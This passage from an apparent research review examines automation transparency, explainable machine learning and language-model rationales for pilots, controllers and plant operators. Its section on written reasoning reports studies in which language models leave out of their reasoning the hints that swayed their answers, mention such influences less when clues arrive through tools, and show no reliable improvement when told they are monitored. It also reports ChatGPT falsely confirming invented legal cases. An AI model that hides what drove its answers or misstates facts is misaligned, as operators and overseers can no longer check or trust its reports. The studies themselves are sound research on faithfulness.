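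| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy, calculated from these rates | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy if they had always accepted | 60% | 90% |

When the Recommender was somewhat confident, the students' own judgement made them 22 percentage points more accurate than if they had always accepted its advice. When it was highly confident, their judgement made them slightly less accurate. If only the number of correct decisions mattered, it would have been best to check the somewhat confident advice carefully and accept all the highly confident advice. But that would also mean accepting every error the Recommender makes with high confidence, and in safety-critical work those may be the errors that matter most.

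An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) was more encouraging. Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence while they dealt with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, that aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. The same rule would fail with a Recommender whose low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time. Confidence labels are therefore most useful when they give the operator reason to act differently. A drop from 75% to 60% in the probability that the aid is right doesn't do this, because its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

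A confidence label also covers only the uncertainty that the designers modelled. The diversion aid could have given Hanover a high confidence rating because its data on the weather, fuel and runway were all good. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of ship collision avoidance, likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates when its second experiment displayed them beside the aid's recommendations.

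### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted their 17 experiments by what the participants had to do. In six, people responded to an aid's proposals, as in the vehicle missions. In three of these, people judged the proposals more accurately when the display was more transparent. According to the review, they correctly accepted more proposals and correctly rejected more. None of the six experiments showed a higher workload. Results were also fairly positive in the five experiments where people supervised automation and sometimes took over, but unclear in the six where they only watched it.

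The review's six studies on proposals include NASA's study of diversion recommendations, which counts as a case of pilots checking less. That is a benefit only if the advice they stopped checking was right. The review could not combine the results statistically because many studies reported too little numerical data.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, did combine results. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives their average effect sizes, which express each change relative to the ordinary variation in the results:

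| Effect of transparency on | Routine work | Work when the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but less than half as much when it failed. With transparency, people also depended more on the automation when it failed, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. These results seem inconsistent, possibly because the two averages came from different experiments.

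Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* found that ten studies did not justify the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten varied studies may be too few to settle the matter. In a separate experiment with 24 people and a machine-learning aid for planning maintenance, Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the aid's rationale improved how people relied on it. These findings are compatible with the results from the vehicle missions if the benefit depends heavily on the task and display.

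### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the best evidence from expert operators. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the displays and results in more detail.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as a controller that regulates a flow or an interlock that blocks an action until conditions are safe. The transparent displays showed this automation's activity next to the component it affected, and further displays and spoken messages gave more detail. With these displays, crews responded faster, noticed more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment,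 they also rated their situation awareness higher when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

The third experiment tested automation that carried out whole procedures during plant start-up. Separate displays showed the automation's current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. The displays had no measurable benefit, and crews who had them noticed fewer deviations and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not easily follow both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

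These crews supervised automation and did not choose between recommendations, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether operators correctly reject bad recommendations. They show that experts can benefit from transparency, and that where the information appears may matter as much as what it contains. For example, a pilot who has to look away from the weather radar to read why an aid prefers an airport could miss something more important than the explanation.

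### Why the results differ

Displays designed for the same level of transparency can take very different amounts of effort to use. Gegoff and colleagues think their participants were faster than those in some other studies because their display used symbols and bars where the others used text. In one experiment in the review, workload was higher when a display added more text.

Operators also have other work to do. In earlier experiments by the Western Australian group, a full display did not make up for the accuracy people lost under high time pressure or with a second task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, in which 24 Army aviators did several tasks at once while automation took over some of them when the workload rose. Displays of the automation's state and reasons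 increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. Aviators without this information understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that designers should hide the information by default and show it selectively or on demand. In the vehicle missions, students were no less accurate when they could request the information than when it was always shown, which supports hiding it to save effort. But the same students did not request it more often when the stakes were higher, so operators may not open an on-demand display when they most need it.

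Some people also use the extra information better than others. According to *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), this information improved accuracy only among participants who were good at keeping their attention on what was relevant. Practice also matters. In the second experiment on choosing a display, the full display had no advantage over the basic one among students who used them in the first block of missions, but it led to better discrimination and faster decisions among those who used them in the last block.

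It is hard to know whether results from students apply to experts. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people who were not experts in the task, and the students in the vehicle missions were still improving when the experiments ended. Experts might make better use of a full display because they know where to look. But they might gain less from it because they already know the information it shows, or they might check the aid's advice less after years of finding it good.

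A reminder to check does not seem to help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested messages that appeared whenever people's trust seemed out of line with the Recommender's performance and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The full display again improved accuracy, but the messages did not, just as the word "Verify" had not helped Skitka's students. More information does not necessarily replace advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, the extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

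### When the answer is not on the screen

Researchers can count correct rejections in the vehicle missions because every mission has a right answer, which a participant with enough time could work out from the weights, scores and symbols on the screen without the Recommender. Participants also know the two kinds of error to look for. They learn after every mission whether they were right, whereas a pilot who diverts to one airport seldom finds out how diverting to another would have turned out.

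Participants can use the chart to detect a missed storm only because the map shows the storm. If both left it out, they would agree, and a careful participant would have more reason to accept the wrong advice. The Hanover recommendation had this kind of fault. A display at all three levels could have given only true reasons and predictions without mentioning traffic.

Raw data can't always show that a forecast is wrong. In two experiments by Short, with 208 and 163 participants, people used a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with it even when it was wrong. In the second, the errors came from a miscalculation, which the raw data could reveal. The raw data seemed to help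 most when the forecast was less reliable, but these were trends rather than firm results.

When an aid's reasons are sound but its forecast is wrong by chance, operators cannot find the error by reading a fuller account of those reasons. They need to know how wrong the forecast could be and whether that would change the decision. Short's rule was to close the school for six inches of snow or more. A two-inch error could change that decision when the forecast is five inches, but not when it is two. Uncertainty is therefore the most useful part of level 3 for such work, although the vehicle displays did not show it.

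For faults like the one at Hanover, the most relevant information is a statement of which factors the aid takes into account. In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who learned in advance which features of the task the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. Operators can learn the limits of an aid's reasoning from such a statement, but they still have to think of the factors the aid leaves out, as the pilots bound for Hamburg had to.

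## Explanations of learned models and language models

The Recommender's designers could display its reasons because it added up a few named quantities, such as 14 minutes for a storm. Training a learned model may adjust millions of internal numbers, but nobody gives any of them a meaning such as "too fast", and each usually affects many predictions. So designers who want to show operators a reason have to work it out afterwards from the model's behaviour.

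### Four explanations of one warning

A hypothetical model predicts whether an airliner's approach will be unstable, meaning the aircraft will still be too fast, too high or not ready to land when it is close to the runway. The crew would then have to abandon the landing and go around. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) describes learned models that researchers have built for related hazards, such as hard landings and slippery runways.

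The invented model warns the crew if it puts the probability of an unstable approach above 50%. Ten miles from the runway it gives 60%, compared with 10% for an average flight. A designer could explain this warning in four ways:

| Method | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input change the prediction? | Speed added 30 points and tailwind added 20 |
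| Counterfactual | What small change would have prevented the warning? | Flying 8 knots slower |
| Surrogate decision tree | Which simple rules give similar predictions? | Warn if the speed is above 180 knots and there is a tailwind |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier approaches were most like this one? | Ten approaches, seven of them unstable |

The best-known form of feature attribution, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *v*(*S*) the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The contribution of input *i* is

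φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the same as revealing the inputs one at a time and averaging, over every possible order, the change that comes with input *i*.

Two inputs have only two orders. Suppose the prediction is 10% when neither input is known, 30% with speed alone, 20% with tailwind alone and 60% with both. The contributions are then:

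- Speed: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points
- Tailwind: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points

The contributions of speed and tailwind, added to the 10% starting point, give the 60% prediction. But speed alone would have added 20 points and tailwind alone 10. The other 20 points come from the combination, since a tailwind makes it harder to slow down in time. SHAP splits these points equally between the two inputs, so a pilot who sees only the contributions cannot tell that the combination matters.

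The model needs a value for every input, so the computer fills in those treated as unknown with values from other flights. Suppose one runway usually has a tailwind, and the model uses the wind but ignores the runway. If the computer fills in winds typical of that runway, the explanation will give the runway credit for a prediction it didn't influence. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021), which used SHAP to explain predictions of runway conditions, avoided this by filling in each unknown input without regard to the known ones. The paper describes the result as true to the model instead of true to the data. However, this method may test the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

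Feature attribution helps a pilot check the model's inputs. If speed has the largest share in the chart, the pilot can compare the model's speed figure with the airspeed indicator. The chart doesn't help the pilot judge whether the approach will be unstable, because a mistaken estimate of 60% could produce the same chart. The crew probably already knows that they are fast, too. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has developed a variant of SHAP that highlights information people are not already using, which seems more promising for experts.

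To produce a counterfactual, a computer searches for the smallest change to the inputs that takes the prediction below 50%. A crew can act on the result, because they can judge whether they have room to lose 8 knots. A strange counterfactual can also expose a bad model, for example if changing the flight number would remove the warning. But several changes may be equally small, and some, such as a change of wind, are beyond the crew's control. And although losing 8 knots would change the model's prediction, the aircraft might still be too fast.

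A surrogate is a simpler model trained to copy the original model's predictions. A pilot can follow a surrogate such as a small decision tree in seconds and may learn from it when to expect warnings. But the original model may have reached the same answer in a different way than the tree. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) combines two of these methods, using SHAP to find the most influential features of a flight path and then building readable rules from them to judge how closely flights kept to a continuous descent.

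Similar past cases provide the most direct evidence about the answer, because a count such as seven unstable approaches out of ten describes what happened to aircraft rather than how the model works. They also suit how experts recognise situations. A pilot could look through the ten and notice that most involved a heavier aircraft. But the computer can compare flights only on the data it has, and ten cases are few. If they were a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

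### Testing faithfulness

Researchers usually test an attribution by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. In the invented example, removing the speed lowers the prediction from 60% to 20%, while removing the tailwind lowers it only to 30%, so ranking speed above tailwind passes the test. An explanation that ranked fuel first would fail if removing it changed nothing.

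Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out two weaknesses of this test. Removing part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change only because the input is strange. Some researchers retrain the model after each removal to avoid this. The result also depends on what replaces the missing part, which favours explanation methods that use the same replacement internally.

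They also tested whether faithful explanations are useful. In experiments with 1,150 online participants, people saw images with an image classifier's answers, some with heatmaps of the parts that mattered most to the answer, and then predicted its answers to new images without heatmaps. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. After 15 examples, people predicted its answers correctly 63% of the time if they had seen no heatmaps and 84% of the time if they had seen the best type. No type of heatmap helped on a varied set of images, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would be useful, or when.

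Even so, machine-learning researchers test faithfulness far more often than usefulness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences. The model classed 56% as testing faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. They also questioned 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem.

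### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers should avoid the need to explain black box models. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, she reasons, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one prediction in ten.

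A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs but calculate them differently. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, a model that uses race could reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

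Rudin proposes instead using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Rudin argues that these are often no less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, though many engineers expect them to be. Three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more.

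People can also see what a readable model leaves out. Judges may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, but they could see this if the model were a short list of rules. Likewise, a pilot could see that no rule in a diversion aid includes traffic, but would have to think to check for it.

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* gives Rudin's claim about accuracy a small test in aviation. The researchers surveyed professional pilots about diversions and expanded the answers into 7,140 scenarios. They then compared a neural network with two models made of if–then rules:

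| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules with combined conditions | 86.3% |
| Neural network | 82.2% |
| Rules with a separate range for each input | 78.3% |

The most accurate model consisted of rules, as Rudin would expect, but the rules that were easiest to read were the least accurate. A pilot can easily check a rule that requires a long runway and a light crosswind. In the combined version, the required runway length depends on the crosswind and the other inputs, which is much harder to work out in one's head. "Accuracy" here means agreement with labels based on pilots' stated preferences, so the figures don't show which model would lead to safer landings.

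The main reply to Rudin is that people may not make better decisions with a model they can read. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case. They also cite a study in which people who could see the intermediate concepts a model had used agreed with it more but were no more accurate.

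This weakens the case for showing readable models to operators during a decision, but not the case for building them. Engineers, accident investigators and regulators can spend days reading a model that a pilot sees for only seconds. They may find faults, such as the missing traffic, before the aid enters service.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. People in that position can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

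Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Those who passed a screening test judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 participants. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, identified with LIME, a method that approximates the AI with a simpler model on cases close to the one in question. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

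On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average combined two opposite effects. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were generally more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, and people with explanations did about 5% better on those mistakes than people who saw only the AI's confidence. This fits Fok and Weld's later argument about checking, although other differences between the tasks could also explain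 it.

The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Better explanations, with highlights chosen by a person instead of the computer, also led to no significant gain on the reviews.

It is still unclear whether explanations in ordinary language help people check an AI's advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right three times in four, but the researchers found no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

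The same experiment tested another kind of reason by showing some participants the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the separate assessments were hidden. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. A pilot could similarly place too much trust in an aid that displays several agreeing reasons when they all come from one faulty sensor.

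There is less evidence from professionals. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted an AI's individual findings from medical images more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. In another study, less experienced clinicians benefited most from more detailed output. Like the clinicians in the first study, the controllers who preferred a plain path and distance to a heatmap preferred evidence about the case. None of these results shows how often professionals catch bad advice with and without an explanation of a learned model.

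### When a language model writes its reasons

A language model can produce a reason in plain English for any answer. It generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before answering.

Suppose a language model advises a crew to go around because the aircraft is 15 knots fast and the tailwind exceeds the limit in the manual. This rationale can be good in three separate ways:

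- It is readable if the crew can understand it, as any pilot could.
- It is faithful if the speed and the tailwind really led to the advice. Perhaps the model would have advised a go-around anyway, because an earlier message mentioned that the captain was inclined to make one.
- It is checkable if the crew can compare its claims with the instruments, the wind report and the manual.

If the crew can confirm both claims, they have a good reason to go around, whether or not the rationale is faithful. A faithful rationale can still contain a false claim, such as an incorrect limit that the model relied on. Even if every claim is true, the rationale may leave out a fact that would change the decision.

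Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model produces an explanation of its answer in the same way as the answer itself, without access to a record of how it produced that answer. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. They could have checked the cases in a legal database. Sarkar recommends that systems provide references users can follow, and arguments for and against an answer, with the arguments clearly labelled as not being an explanation.

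The argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model uses its earlier text to predict what follows, but researchers have to test whether that reasoning does.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found such an acknowledgement in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

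Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The average was 53.9% for hints about what the user preferred. These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

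For operators, the most important result may be the difference between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A pilot who reads only a short final answer could therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning, but reading the full reasoning would take time the pilot may not have.

How fully a model's reasoning explains its answer also depends on where the model got its information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 openly available models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings or level of expertise. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material that arrived through a software tool, such as emails. When a model adapted its answer to the preference, the researchers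 checked whether the decision to do so appeared in its reasoning. For all 15 models, it appeared less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

A cockpit aid would also receive much of its information, such as weather reports and aircraft data, through tools. But a model has a more obvious reason to mention a crosswind than a political preference. Researchers would need to repeat the test with flight data to learn how often an aviation aid leaves out something that influenced its advice.

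Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether language models' written reasoning responds to the facts of a medical case. They changed details in exam questions, for example from acute to chronic mountain sickness. One model still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of such changes, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

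Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. In those cases, keeping that answer was not an error, but a doctor could not have told from the reasoning whether the model had taken the change into account. Inserting errors into the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the answers often did not depend on the reasoning. Most of the 14 models were small or old by 2026 standards, and the rate varied from 26% to 96% between models, so the average is a poor guide to any particular aid.

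*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study with a similar result. Only about 10% of the reasoning steps independently affected the prediction, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them.

A model can score highly on medical exams without reasoning soundly. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares such a model to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will answer many questions correctly but fail when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart trace. A clinician who reads a fluent rationale for each correct answer would have no warning of that failure.

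### Language-model aids in aviation

Several teams have given language models access to aircraft manuals so that the models can look up relevant passages before answering. If the aid also displays the passage, the pilot can check the answer against it, as participants could with the source paragraphs in the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues. But even a genuine passage may not apply to the situation, for example if it covers a normal take-off and the aircraft is at a hot, high airport.

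*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports such an error in a flight simulator. Pilots had to take off from Telluride, a high airport in the Colorado mountains, in a fully loaded light aircraft at 39°C. The aircraft's 419-page handbook specified taking off with the flaps up, whereas most training aircraft take off better with them slightly extended. Eleven pilots could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model connected to the relevant manuals, but only two did so during this flight. The model gave both wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed.

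The published percentages imply that five of the nine who did not consult the model also crashed, so the study cannot show how much the model raised the risk. But it does illustrate how an experienced person can come to accept bad advice. The model's answer matched what pilots had learned in other aircraft and, according to the researchers, settled doubts worth pursuing. The pilots had the 419-page handbook while they planned the flight and could have checked the setting then, but they could not have searched it during take-off.

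*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models' radio messages with a human controller's. Giving the models a sample transcript made eight of them sound more like the controller but did not improve their scores from automated judges. The researchers conclude that the models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions, and recommend limiting them to tasks such as drafting routine messages or screening recordings.

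Checking an explanation is easy when the task is monitoring readbacks, in which pilots repeat a clearance to confirm it. In *SCOPE* (2026), a language model identifies errors in readbacks and explains them. If it reports that the controller cleared an aircraft to 8,000 feet and the pilot read back 9,000, the controller can confirm this by comparing two short messages. Two other language models rated the accuracy of the explanations at 4.66 and 4.81 out of 5. The reported ratings don't come from controllers, so they don't show whether the explanations would help during live work.

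Trials with pilots have mostly measured their opinions. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated answers that an aid had drawn from a combat manual. The average ratings for three language models ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, and the pilots thought the relevance of the retrieved passages most needed improvement. Three pilots and five questions are too few to show how often the aid is wrong or whether pilots would notice.

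*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, one with an assistant that searches documents from a tablet and one without. Stanford University researchers worked on the assistant with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Some of them had earlier connected a language model to a flight simulator, with live flight data, weather and aircraft documents, in *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, the researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and how well the pilots diagnosed faults that were hard to interpret. They were still analysing the results in January 2026. The comparison could show whether the assistant helped overall, but to find out whether pilots can catch its mistakes, researchers would also have to record what it got wrong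 and what the pilots did next.

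## Aids that leave the judgement to the operator

An explanation usually arrives together with the answer it explains, so the operator has to work backwards from the answer to the situation. Some designers reverse this order. Their aids supply facts, limits or criticism, and the operator forms a judgement first. The four main designs differ in what the operator does before the aid offers an opinion, if it offers one at all:

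| Design | What the aid provides | What the operator does first |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-space display | A picture of which actions are safe | Chooses among the safe actions |
| Status display | The condition of the aircraft or plant | Works out what the condition requires |
| Critic | Comments on a plan | Makes the plan |
| Continuous support | Facts and warnings during normal work | Prepares for problems before they occur |

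The main argument for these designs is that every aid leaves something out. Smith, McCoy and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that a computer system's knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. An operator who has already thought about the situation should be more likely to notice what is missing.

### Pilots who drew their own routes

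Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this argument on 30 airline pilots. Each pilot worked on four problems in which thunderstorms lay on or near the planned route. Ten pilots sketched new routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a route as soon as each problem began.

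In the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a bad route between two severe storms that might have grown together, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could set limits and four of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

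The computer automatically showed its bad route to ten pilots. Nine of them still worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected a western route because of turbulence near its end, then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred a western route. The pilot who reached the same bad route by sketching chose each leg by looking only at the next few points, and never compared going east with going west.

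In the first problem, sketching drew pilots' attention to the weather. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but the computer's route turned back towards the destination close to the storm's edge. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer flew that one. Of the ten who could only sketch, two flew it and six kept further from the storm. To draw a route, these ten had to zoom in and pick the next point where the route passed the storm, and some then remarked that the storm might move further than forecast. The other pilots mostly looked at the whole route on a map of the United States and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the comparison provides evidence about what pilots noticed but doesn't show which group decided better.

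Sketching also led to some poor routes. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch flew south of a storm into headwinds, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. The southern route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who could only sketch had not looked at the winds. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot sketched a detour that used 24% more fuel than the better western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that doing more of the work keeps people safe. They advise designers to weigh the errors people make without suggestions against the errors that bad suggestions cause.

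### Showing which actions are safe

A display can narrow the options and leave the operator to choose. Around 1990, the engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design, in which the display shows the limits that physics and procedures place on the operator's actions. In air traffic control, this led to displays of the solution space, the set of actions that keep aircraft apart and meet the other requirements.

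*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares three such displays. The first marks the unsafe headings and speeds around the selected aircraft, and the second marks the places where a conflict would occur if the aircraft flew straight towards them. The third marks where the controller could safely add a turning point to the route.

The calculation behind the first display is short. Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is 40 miles east and 40 miles south of A, and is flying north at the same speed. Let **r** be A's position relative to B, and **v** its velocity relative to B. If neither aircraft turns, they will be closest after a time

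*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

and the distance between them will then be

*d* = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|.

With the eastward part first, **r** is (−40, 40) and **v** is (8, −8). This gives *t* = 640 / 128 = 5 minutes and *d* = 0, so the aircraft will collide if they are at the same level. If A immediately turns through an angle θ in either direction, the closest distance becomes about 56.6 × sin(θ/2) miles. To stay 5 miles from B, A has to turn a little more than 10 degrees. The display repeats this calculation for every heading and colours the unsafe ones, which here form a band from 10 degrees left of A's course to 10 degrees right of it.

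The controller can then turn A right to pass behind B, or left to pass in front. The choice may depend on factors that the display leaves out, such as a storm or the next sector's traffic. The controller can check at a glance that a heading lies outside the band, but the band will be wrong if the positions, speeds or intended routes used to calculate it are wrong. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries, introduced such a display in 2024. According to Zou and colleagues, experiments have found that these displays support controllers well, but they do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, and controllers who use them often miss the best solution.

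Their own planner searches the same space that controllers see. It finds all the points the aircraft could safely fly to next from its present position. It then moves to the most promising point and repeats the process until it reaches the sector exit. It discards points that would delay the aircraft by more than five minutes, require a turn of more than 60 degrees or lie within 10 miles of the previous turn.

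In simulations of 20 aircraft at one level in a Dutch sector, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft. It found a conflict-free path for 98.95% of the aircraft and delayed those by 15 seconds on average. When limited to one turning point, as the third type of display is, it found a path for only 91.25%.

A controller could see the proposed path and the conflicts it avoids in one picture, and would easily understand why the aircraft cannot fly straight on. A path with several turns is harder to check because the safe area changes at every turn. The planner also handles aircraft one at a time and treats the paths it has already planned as fixed obstacles, so an aircraft may be given a detour only because another was planned first. The simulations left out changes of level and speed, and Zou and colleagues have not tested the planner with controllers. They point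 out that a person can inspect an algorithm's steps without understanding them.

### Reporting the condition instead of the action

Ice on an aircraft can cause two problems that need nearly opposite responses. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If the tail stalls, lowering the nose can make the stall worse, and the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps. A command display shows the pilot what to do, whereas a status display shows the condition, such as ice on the tail, and leaves the response to the pilot.

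Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that could supply this information. It measures how ice changes the aircraft's performance and control, so the whole aircraft acts as an ice sensor. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid.

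Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, especially if they had a command display or were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

One likely reason is that pilots can compare a reported condition with other evidence, such as the feel of the controls, before they choose a response. To check a command, they first have to work out what condition would justify it. But a false report can still lead to the wrong action. When the Patriot system classified the British Tornado as a missile, it was also reporting a status, and the crew decided to fire.

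### Commenting on the operator's plan

A critic is a program that examines the operator's own plan and comments on it. Critics can work with limited knowledge, so they suit tasks too open-ended for a computer to solve completely, according to a report by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence laboratory.

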